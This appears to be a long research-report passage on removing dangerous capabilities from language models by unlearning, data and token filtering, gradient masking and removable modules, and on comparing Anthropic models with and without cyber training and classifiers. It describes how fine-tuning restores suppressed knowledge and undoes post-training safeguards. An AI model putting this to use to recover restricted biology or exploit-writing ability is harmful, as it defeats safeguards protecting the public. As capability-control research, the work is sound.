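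It is difficult to remove a target permanently without damaging the rest of the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend to be reversible or too destructive. Xu and colleagues edited only the most influential weights and reported seemingly irreversible unlearning with little other damage. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and training on unrelated text raised it to only 31.5. But accuracy on retained text also fell by 14 points, and training on unrelated text is a much weaker test than training on the forget set itself.

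### Measuring entanglement by relearning

Deeb and Roger chose facts that don't help with one another so that any recovery would indicate suppression. A company could adapt their design to measure entanglement by choosing subjects that might help with one another and adding a never-trained baseline. It would train both the unlearned model *U* and the baseline *B* on biology, without any virology, and test them on virology. If *s* is the virology score and the subscript *T* marks a model after the biology training, then

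$$\text{learned} = s(B_T) - s(B)$$

$$\text{uncovered} = [s(U_T) - s(U)] - [s(B_T) - s(B)]$$

Suppose training on biology raises the unlearned model's virology score from 30 to 55 and the baseline's from 35 to 40. The baseline gained only 5 points from the training, so about 20 of the unlearned model's 25 points came from knowledge it had never lost. If the baseline had risen from 35 to 58, nearly all the recovery would come from the biology training, and better unlearning would hardly help. This subtraction is approximate, because the models start from different scores and points may be easier to gain at some levels than at others.

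The first quantity is an entry in a transfer matrix, measured on the baseline model that was never trained on virology. This kind of transfer should best predict whether a limit will last. The original model's entry could be near zero because it already knows virology, and the unlearned model's entry would mix learning with the reversal of suppression. The company could test many retained subjects with one small baseline by fine-tuning separate copies on immunology, ecology and law. It would have to keep the question format the same, so that familiarity with the format wasn't mistaken for knowledge of the subject.

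Suppression can't explain a recovered capability if the developer successfully filtered the target out before training. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that further training a filtered genome model on related material generalised to a closely related held-out group, but much less to more distant groups. Relatedness therefore predicted where the limit set by filtering would not last, although Wei, Siegel and Henderson caution in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the model's predictive abilities remain modest.

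## Limits built in during training

A developer who plans a limit before training can use data filtering or gradient routing instead of unlearning. If either works, the weights contain little suppressed knowledge for later training to uncover. If the model still loses ability in neighbouring fields or quickly relearns the restricted subject, the cause is then more likely to be overlap between the subjects. Forecasts of entanglement should therefore be tested against experiments that use these methods.

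### Leaving out documents about dangerous biology

The largest models come from *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. They targeted the knowledge behind WMDP's biology questions, which cover topics such as reverse genetics and viral vectors.

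The filter uses 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the target. The strictest version dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. Much of that text was harmless. The terms include "bioinformatics" and "complement activation", an ordinary part of the immune response. In a test on mixed documents, the list caught 98 per cent of those about the target, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were about the target.

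Even so, the average score on general tests fell by less than one percentage point, probably because a large collection of text repeats itself, so the model could learn most of the lost general knowledge from other documents. The researchers also kept the total amount of training the same.

How much of the target they seem to have removed depends on the test. WMDP's multiple-choice questions can often be guessed without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, while the strictly filtered model scored 40. The researchers therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, filtering lowered accuracy from 43.2 to 34.7 per cent. Random guessing would score 25, so the filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. But it did no better than chance when it had to rate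 each answer without seeing the other options, so some of the margin it kept probably came from skill at multiple-choice tests.

The filtered models were also hard to retrain. They resisted over ten times as much fine-tuning on papers about the target as models with the best safeguards added after training, in tests that ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but didn't restore the target capability in the filtered models at all. Restoring it therefore requires specialist text, which may be expensive to collect. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

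For the adjacent domain, the researchers used high-school and college biology exams but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the target. That is reasonable for checking that the model retains ordinary biology knowledge, but it excludes the closest subjects, where damage is most likely.

### Leaving out single words

The medical text that Rathi and Radford wanted to remove was scattered through their training data. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents their classifier flagged as medical, only about half the tokens were medical. Filtering whole documents therefore discarded roughly as much non-medical text as medical text, and left many medical fragments in the remaining documents.

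They filtered tokens in two ways. In one, the model still reads the medical words but never learns to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model doesn't see them either. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a slowdown in compute:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and plot their loss on medical articles against the compute each one used.
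2. Train a filtered model and measure its loss on the same articles.
3. Read off the plot how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach that loss.
4. Divide the filtered model's compute by this amount.

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered, same loss}}}$$

For the largest model, replacing medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering documents.

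These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. In this kind of training, the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical articles about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest model in the series, so the exact figure seems to depend on extending the trend line beyond the data, but token filtering clearly removed far more.

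The models' answers confirm this. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Rathi and Radford report that token filtering slightly lowered scores on multiple-choice biology questions and had no effect on more distant subjects. When they varied the filter to remove between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens, stricter filters raised the loss on biology articles as well as medical ones. The harm to biology therefore depends on how strict a filter the developer chooses, and no single figure describes it.

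Two choices probably make biology look more separable than it would be in practice. Rathi and Radford removed medical passages from the biology articles they used for testing, and a model without medical knowledge would do worst on those passages. They also counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, and non-medical genetics and biochemistry as knowledge to retain. The experiment shows that a model can lose all the medical parts of biology together and keep the rest, but not that it can lose virology and keep immunology.

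Filtering also has to start early. In models with up to 521 million parameters, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40 per cent of the way through training.

### Confining a subject to part of the network

Filtering needs good labels, because a model learns from whatever the filter misses. Gradient routing is meant to tolerate mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version called selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues adapted to produce their six models. They too trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with biology as the target and medicine, chemistry and the environment as the adjacent domains. Masking works as follows:

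1. Reserve a small part of every layer for biology.
2. When an article is labelled as biology, use the whole network to predict it and compute the gradients as usual. Then set the gradients of all the unreserved weights to zero, so that only the reserved weights learn. With one unreserved and one reserved weight, a gradient of (0.3, 0.2) becomes (0, 0.2).
3. For a tenth of the other articles, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
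4. Train on the remaining articles in the ordinary way, updating all the weights.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Mislabelled biology enters at the fourth step, but by then the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, so it should absorb most of what the model learns from a stray biology article. Shilov and colleagues tested this on smaller models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The equivalent of less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas filtering would have let all of it through.

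The Wikipedia experiment compared masking with two filters. One removed only the biology articles, and the other also removed articles from adjacent domains. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. Higher figures mean the limited model is worse.

| Method | Biology | Adjacent domains | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
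| Filter out biology and adjacent domains | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models used the same total compute on the remaining articles, and so trained more on general subjects.

The 7 per cent is these experiments' most direct estimate of what neighbouring fields lose when a subject is missing. It may be too low, because each article had only one label and the articles on medicine still contained some biology. Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter would have done more harm.

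With masking, the same neighbouring subjects lost 38 per cent. The articles and labels were identical, so the difference can't be due to the subjects. The reserved part of the model probably held some knowledge of medicine and chemistry as well as biology, so deleting it removed that too. Masking also removed somewhat more biology, so the comparison isn't at an equal reduction in the target. Even so, a forecast based only on the two subjects would miss a large part of the damage.

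Comparing the two filters shows that neighbouring subjects help only a little with biology. A model whose training data included articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, but none on biology, predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 per cent of the compute. Without the neighbouring subjects, the figure was 4 per cent. The ordinary model therefore learned to predict biology articles almost entirely from other biology articles. Part of the reason may be that many of Wikipedia's biology articles are short entries on single species, and chemistry articles don't help a model predict details such as where a particular moth lives.

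Relearning gave a similar result. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model on biology:

| Model | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 |
| Biology filtered out | 325 |
| Biology and adjacent domains filtered out | 350 |
| Selective masking | 350 |

The masked model relearned as slowly as the filtered ones, so deleting the reserved part seems to have removed the knowledge rather than suppressed it. Of the two filtered models, the one that had read about medicine, chemistry and the environment needed only 25 fewer steps out of 350 to relearn biology. The true difference may be larger, because the other model could have learned some of those subjects from the mixture as it relearned biology. Still, the gap should have been much wider if these neighbouring fields were important prerequisites for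 predicting biology articles.

Strict isolation has a drawback for developers who want to offer a model both with and without the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues' model was poor at biology even before they deleted that part. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85 per cent less compute. When they let biology text update some of the shared weights, this figure fell to 30 per cent, but deleting the reserved part then removed less biology (88 per cent instead of 99).

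### Removable modules for four fields

Roland and colleagues extended this approach to several fields, giving each its own module. In their main experiment, they trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general web text, papers and code. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code.

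When the model trains on a virology paper, the main network and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from the paper, and the main network learns from it half the time. When the model trains on general text, the main network always learns, and a randomly chosen module takes part a fifth of the time so that the main network learns to work with or without modules.

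To compare models, they use a compute ratio. Let *s*(ℓ) be the number of training steps an ordinary model needs to reach a loss of ℓ on a field. Then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\text{loss of the limited model})}{s(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}$$

For example, the filtered story model's ratio on deadline stories was 0.65. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for retained fields and a low one for the target.

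Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, the average ratio for removed topics was 0.77 after deleting modules and 0.78 after filtering, and brief retraining on those topics raised the ratios to 0.86 and 0.87. With an unlearning method, the same retraining raised the ratio from 0.84 to 0.98, so the method had hidden the topics rather than removed them. Results on the four realistic fields followed the same pattern, and general performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model.

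Roland and colleagues also varied how often the main network learned from text about the removable topics. This shows what isolation costs:

| Compute ratio | Main network never learns from the topics | Always learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Retained topics | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Removed topics | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Removed topics after retraining | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Sharing improved performance on everything the developer wanted to keep, but it also left more of the removed topics in the model and made them easier to restore. Here transfer and entanglement rose together, as they must if one is to predict the other. But the topics were the same throughout, so the change came from the developer's choice of training method. Some of the improvement in general stories may also have come from updating the main network more often.

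Missing labels weaken filtering more than they weaken module deletion. With half the labels missing, deleting modules from a 400-million-parameter model lowered its ratio on the removed fields to 0.60, while the filtered model's ratio stayed at 0.85. A developer who saw only the filtered model might conclude that virology is hard to separate from general text, when the problem was the missing labels.

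This experiment comes closest to what the company in the opening example wants, because the removed text was virology research papers and the general web text stayed in. Roland and colleagues removed Lisp from the general code, but they don't describe removing virology from the web text, so their filtered model was probably still trained on a fair amount of basic virology. They didn't measure biology or immunology separately, and their average over all general text could hide damage to either.

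One result hints that filtering also makes the model worse at general text. In the experiment with missing labels, perfect filtering lowered the ratio on general text to 0.92, while filtering with half the labels missing left it at 0.99. Roland and colleagues suggest that the sensitive text had helped the model with general text. But the two filtered models differed by only about half a per cent of their training data, which seems too little to explain a gap equivalent to 7 per cent of the compute.

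### Separation in larger models

Every group that varied model size found that separation improved with size. The slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured grew steadily with model size. Leakage in the English and Spanish experiment fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The compute ratios on removed fields fell for both filtering and modules as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while those on general text held steady.

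Roland and colleagues' explanation is that a small model improves at predicting virology papers mostly by learning English, which it can learn from any text. A larger model already knows English, so it improves by learning virology, which it can learn only from texts about virology. If this is right, experiments on small models make fields look more entangled than they are in large models, because much of what a small model knows is common to every subject.

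However, these measures compare each limited model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed fields in absolute terms. Suppose the loss on virology is 3.0 for a small ordinary model and 3.1 for a small filtered one, and the losses for large models are 2.0 and 2.5. The gap is five times as large for the large models, but the large filtered model is still better at virology than the small ordinary one. A regulator concerned about what a model can help someone do should care more about the absolute level than about the gap.

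The improvement in resistance to relearning comes partly from the design of the test. Roland and colleagues retrained every model on half a million tokens, which was about a fifth of all the text the smallest ordinary model had seen on a field, but only about 0.2 per cent for the largest. They acknowledge that this would make larger models look harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford instead measured how much retraining a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. As a share of the original training compute, larger models needed less. But filtering lost its advantage more slowly than unlearning did. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

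Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool. These experiments used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about whether this would happen in the models that companies now sell.

### How the pairs of fields compare

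Studies use different measures, but most can be converted to the compute an ordinary model would need to match the limited model on the target capability, as a percentage of the compute used to train the limited model. A 30-fold slowdown, for example, is about 3 per cent. Lower percentages mean the capability was removed more thoroughly.

| Target removed | Method and model size | Compute needed to match it on the target | Retained field tested | Cost to that field |
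|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology (*Deep Ignorance*) | Document filtering, 6.9 billion | Not comparable (accuracy fell from 43.2 to 34.7%) | School and college biology | Little or none; general tests fell by under 1 point |
| Medicine (Rathi and Radford) | Token filtering, 1.8 billion | About 0.01% | Biology | Slight fall in test scores |
| Medicine (Rathi and Radford) | Document filtering, 1.8 billion | About 3% | Biology | Similar test scores to token filtering |
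| Biology (Shilov and colleagues) | Document filtering, 254 million | 5% | Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% of compute |
| Biology (Shilov and colleagues) | Selective masking, 254 million | 1% | Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% of compute |
| Story topics (Roland and colleagues) | Modules, 26 million | 77% | Other story topics | 6% of compute |
| Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp (Roland and colleagues) | Modules with half the labels missing, 400 million | 60% | General text | 4% of compute |

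This table isn't a reliable way to rank the pairs. The much worse results in the last two rows don't mean that virology is harder to separate from general text than medicine is from biology. Each of the four fields made up only 0.25 per cent of the training data, so even the ordinary model learned little from those texts, and the general web text taught both models some of the same things. But biology made up 3.7 per cent of the Wikipedia text, and nearly all of what the model knew about it came from the articles that the filter removed.

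The choice of fields is a more serious problem. In most cases the researchers could identify the target by its source or by an existing label, such as a programming language or a Wikipedia category. They also tended to leave the most closely related subjects out of the knowledge they tried to keep. Rathi and Radford counted virology and immunology as parts of medicine, and *Deep Ignorance* excluded virology from the biology to be kept. These choices make sense for showing that a method works, but they leave out the pairs that a forecast would most need to identify as inseparable. A predictor that rated every pair in the table as separable would therefore look accurate.

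Most of the targets are also bodies of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works well for precise scientific facts, which appear in a small number of documents, and poorly for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any special knowledge. General skills such as planning an experiment resemble tendencies in that a model can learn them from many kinds of text. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text about medicine, so it would miss text that improves medical ability without mentioning medicine. Lisp is the target closest to a skill, but Roland and colleagues tested how well the model predicted Lisp code, not whether it could write a working program. Even for the fields that did separate, a rise in prediction loss doesn't show how much less a model could help someone in a laboratory. These results also don't rule out Anthropic's concern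 that some capabilities may be impossible to separate.

The story models could supply the missing measurements of collateral damage. Some of them have 20 removable topics out of 48. Deleting one topic at a time and measuring the loss on each of the other 47 would show the damage for 940 ordered pairs in a single model. The models have only 26 million parameters, so it would also be practical to measure transfer between the same topics and check whether it predicts which ones are damaged. Children's stories are very different from virology, but some story topics overlap much more than others, so the test would include pairs in which deleting one topic might damage the other.

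## What released models show

The limits described so far come from tests on fairly small models. In 2026, Anthropic released several commercial models after holding back their training in cybersecurity. It also gave vetted organisations a model that is stronger in that field. Nobody designed these releases as a test, but comparing the models is a natural experiment that can show what happens to a restricted capability as models improve in general.

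### Models without deliberate cyber training

The first of these models was Claude Opus 4.7. During its training, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other capabilities. The announcement doesn't describe the method or the results.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested several models on expert-level cyber tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Opus 4.7 passed 48.6 per cent of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 52.4 per cent, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, and GPT-5.5 71.4 per cent. But Opus 4.7 was also weaker than Mythos Preview in general, so its lower score doesn't show that the efforts to reduce its cyber capabilities worked. Measuring their effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without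 them.

Anthropic took a simpler approach with the next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It intentionally avoided training them on cyber tasks, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The models still learned from internet text, which contains plenty about software security, so Anthropic withheld specialised training rather than filtering the data.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a small group of partners. It reports several tests, all run with safeguards switched off:

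- OSS-Fuzz asks a model to find flaws in open-source programs without hints, and then to build an exploit, meaning a working attack that uses the flaw.
- Firefox 147 gives a model crashes that an earlier model found in an old version of the browser, and asks it to build an exploit from one of them.
- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and counts how many of 16 milestones towards a full exploit a model reaches.
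- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry a simulated operation through many dependent stages.

The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed. On full Firefox exploits, for example, Mythos 5 scored 79.6 points higher than Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 scored 43.6 points higher than Opus 4.8, which is 55 per cent of the gap.

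| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, average milestones | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
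| CyScenarioBench, scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5 found flaws in about twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic avoided cyber training for both. The company attributes the improvement to general capability, which is plausible because a model that understands a program well enough to repair it can often identify how it might fail. In entanglement terms, a retained capability (programming) helped restore the target capability (finding flaws).

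The evidence that Opus 5 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws is weaker than the 99 per cent figure makes it look. The later Mythos 5.1 built more exploits than either model, but Anthropic reports that it found flaws in only 78.7 per cent of targets. All three may have reached the highest practical score on this test, in which case it can no longer distinguish them. The Firefox test supplies the crashes, so a partial success there looks more like the first stage of building an exploit, though Anthropic interprets it as a sign of skill at finding flaws.

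Opus 5 lagged behind Mythos 5 more clearly at finishing exploits. Of the Firefox trials with at least partial success, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 13 per cent, Opus 5 in 60 per cent and Mythos 5 in 98 per cent.

One explanation is that writing exploits requires specialised knowledge that Mythos 5 had and Opus 5 lacked. If so, withholding cyber training removed something that general training doesn't replace. Another is that exploits require more steps, so small differences in reliability compound. Over ten independent steps, a reliability of 95 per cent per step for Opus 5 and 99.8 per cent for Mythos 5 would produce their rates of 60 and 98 per cent, even if both models had the same cyber knowledge.

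If Opus 5 lacked knowledge, its successors should continue to lag unless Anthropic trains them on cyber tasks. If it lacked reliability, the gap should close as models improve at long tasks of any kind.

ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 869 known flaws within a time limit. The blogger thezvi observed in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when given two hours but fell behind when given six. The models differed mainly in what they could do with more time, which suggests that Opus 5 wasn't missing basic knowledge. A general lack of persistence can't easily explain the result either, because Opus 5 was strong at long tasks in other fields.

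Whatever the cause, withholding cyber training did not keep cyber capability fixed. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 produced 2 full exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. A regulator who knew only that a developer had avoided cyber training would know very little about the model's cyber capability.

Anthropic published Mythos Preview's system card in April 2026 and restricted access to the model largely because of its cyber capabilities. R&D World reports that it failed to score on 23.3 per cent of OSS-Fuzz targets, which means it found flaws in about 77 per cent. Opus 5, released to the public less than four months later, found flaws in 79.4 per cent. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore delayed public access to this level of flaw-finding by less than four months. The delay may have been somewhat longer for writing exploits, since Opus 5 scored 52.4 per cent on full Firefox exploits, compared with 70.8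 per cent for Mythos Preview.

### Little sign of damage to programming

The other half of entanglement is whether limiting one capability harms others, and here the Opus models look much better. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 outperformed every other model on the software engineering test Frontier-Bench, including Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. Leaving out cyber training evidently didn't prevent Opus 5 from becoming excellent at programming.

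Opus 5 might have been even better with cyber training, since practice at finding flaws could teach a model to write safer code. Measuring the loss from leaving that training out would require a second Opus 5 that had it. But any loss was small enough that the model still led its field.

Cybersecurity therefore seems to depend more on programming than programming does on cybersecurity. A model that can program already has much of what it needs to find security flaws, and it needs little specialised cyber training to program well. A single entanglement score for the pair would average a serious problem with a minor one, so a developer would need separate forecasts of how much the target capability will return and how much the retained skill will suffer.

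### Other differences between the models

Several things besides withheld training might explain the gap in exploits between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, so the comparison doesn't isolate that training's effect.

A difference in general ability, at least as measured by Anthropic's capability index, does not explain why Mythos 5 writes more exploits than Opus 5. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Opus 5 scored 160.73 (95 per cent interval 157.35 to 167.11) and Mythos 5 scored 159.46 (156.30 to 165.46), so the intervals overlap almost entirely. Models with similar scores can still differ in ways that matter, since one might be better at office work and the other at low-level programming.

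The two models may also differ in size, but Anthropic doesn't state how many parameters either has. A larger model may learn more rare facts about particular programs from the same text, even if better training lets a smaller model match it on most benchmarks.

The Opus 5 card also gives little detail about the training data. It describes a proprietary mix of internet text, other datasets and synthetic data, but not how much of the general programming practice resembled cyber work. Debugging a crash is ordinary software engineering, but it is also good preparation for building an exploit. A model "not trained on cyber tasks" may therefore have had a little relevant practice or a lot. The same uncertainty applies to Mythos 5, so comparing the two models can't tell us the effect per unit of cyber training.

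Anthropic ran every test in the table. It built the OSS-Fuzz evaluation itself and the Firefox one in a collaboration with Mozilla. The company has an interest in showing that a publicly available model is less dangerous than a restricted one. In ExploitGym, the model under test also judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw, so a mistake there could change its score.

Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally good at OSS-Fuzz exploits, a split as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The CyScenarioBench result depends on nine scenarios, so if one model always solved a scenario that the other never solved, that would produce roughly the 13.3-point gap. The Firefox gap is much larger, at 131 full exploits compared with 221 in 250 trials. Chance is unlikely to explain it, even though the trials are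 not fully independent because they consist of five attempts at each of 50 crash categories.

Comparing two skills in the same two models helps with some of these problems. A difference in size or general ability should affect both finding and exploiting, so a gap in only one suggests a more specific cause. But this only works if there is room for higher scores on both tests, and there may not be on the finding test.

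### The institute's network simulations

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where a model starts at a given point and must reach a set goal. The institute's results, reproduced in Anthropic's system card, show a smaller gap than Anthropic's own tests.

| Simulation | Opus 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (a company network) | Completed in 8 of 10 attempts | Similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview |
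| Doing Life (a company network with basic defences) | Reached step 22 of 23 at best | Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached 21 at best but did better on average |
| Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | Not completed | More steps on average than Mythos 5, fewer than Mythos Preview |

The institute judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they had gained access. In earlier tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, ARY News reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A model without deliberate cyber training therefore did at least as well as some of the strongest models available a few months before.

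These numbers are also imprecise. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. A moderate difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could easily go unnoticed.

The institute's results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's, because the simulations reward different skills. The simulated networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a model may make progress without developing a difficult new exploit. Planning, persistence and ordinary technical knowledge may be enough, and a good general model has all of these. CyScenarioBench also tests long operations, but it includes defensive monitoring that responds to the model, whereas nobody acts on alarms in the institute's simulations.

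A developer's forecast would therefore depend on what the developer means by cyber capability. A developer who wanted to prevent a model from writing new browser exploits could conclude that withholding training had helped, but would see almost no benefit if the goal were to prevent attacks on poorly defended offices. The target has to be a specific harmful task, because two tasks in the same field can respond very differently to the same limit.

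### Models that share the same weights

Anthropic's announcement describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as configurations of "the same underlying model". Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, so the two can appear to differ in cyber capability. Comparing them shows how well the safeguards work but provides no evidence about whether a capability is separable.

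On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag. The classifiers intervened throughout Anthropic's cyber evaluations, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. Someone who could test only the public version might easily conclude that the model had lost most of its cyber capability, although its weights can produce full Firefox exploits in 98 per cent of trials.

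Opus 5 also has classifiers, which Anthropic uses to make distinctions it didn't make in training. The classifiers let users look for flaws in source code, which developers do routinely, but block requests to find flaws in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. The two tasks draw on much of the same ability, so it would be hard to limit one in the weights without limiting the other.

### What happened to the gap

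The gap between the public and restricted models didn't last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published two months after the one for Opus 5, reports that the new model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says it performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work.

If Anthropic continued to avoid cyber training, the result supports the view that Opus 5 lacked reliability rather than specialised knowledge. General improvement would then have closed the gap in exploits, as it apparently had in finding flaws. If Anthropic changed its policy, the result is not evidence of how long withholding that training works. An outside observer needs to know the training policy for every model in such a series, because a single undisclosed change makes the later comparisons useless.

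The strongest model has since moved ahead again. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives these results:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |

Mythos 5.2 has the same weights as the public Fable 5.2, so its lead over Opus 5.5 again comes from a difference between the underlying models, not from safeguards. The CyScenarioBench scores may not be comparable with those for Opus 5, since the set of scenarios could have changed.

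### Correlations across many models

Researchers can also look for relationships between capabilities by collecting benchmark scores for many released models. If models that are good at biology are nearly always good at virology, one might suspect that the two are hard to separate. Factor analysis extends this idea from pairs of tests to whole collections of them. With a single general factor, the score of model *m* on test *t* is

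$$s_{mt} = a_t + \lambda_t g_m + u_{mt}$$

Here $a_t$ is the average score on the test, $g_m$ is the model's general ability, and $\lambda_t$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability. The remainder, $u_{mt}$, includes the model's particular strengths and noise. General ability explains a large share of the variance in scores if the remainders are small.

This share can be high even when there is little evidence behind it. For example, a single component explains about 93 per cent of the differences between Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on four rows of the first table, scaled to equal variance. Those rows are flaws found on OSS-Fuzz, full exploits on OSS-Fuzz, full Firefox exploits, and completed scenarios. The result is weaker evidence for a general cyber ability than it appears, because random numbers for three models and four tests would give an average of about 72 per cent. A convincing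 estimate needs many more models, preferably from different developers, because successive models from one company share data and methods.

Capability indices rely on the same idea. Anthropic's index, a version of one by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a statistical model to give each AI model one overall score. The score summarises general ability but doesn't show that a single ability is enough to describe a model. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on the choice of benchmarks, but it can't reveal a specialised ability that few benchmarks measure.

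Even if a general factor explained nearly all the variance between models, a developer might still be able to remove one capability without removing the others. Models differ mostly because some had more computing power, more data and better training, which improve many skills together. The sizes of people's left and right hands are closely correlated for a similar reason, but losing one hand doesn't make a person lose the other.

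An invented example shows how much the correlation depends on which models developers have chosen to build:

| Model | Biology score | Virology score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 40 |
| E (trained like D, but without virology) | 80 | 5 |

Across the first four models, the correlation is exactly 1, and a general factor explains all the variation. Adding model E lowers the correlation to 0.35. The subjects are the same, but no one tried to separate them in the first four models.

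The first four models show what happens when $g_m$ in the equation changes. A capability limit is meant to change $u_{mt}$ for one test without changing $g_m$. A researcher can't predict the effect of such a limit from data on changes in $g_m$ unless they also know how the network produces both skills.

A low correlation doesn't show that two skills are unrelated, either. The OSS-Fuzz test is designed so that a model must find a flaw before it can exploit it. Yet across Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the share of targets in which a model found a flaw has a correlation of −0.34 with its number of full exploits. That correlation is mostly noise, because the three models differ so little at finding flaws.

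Exceptions to a general pattern are more useful than the pattern. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have nearly the same general score but very different rates of full Firefox exploits. Such pairs show that one capability can differ at least that much between models while another stays nearly the same, but they don't show why.

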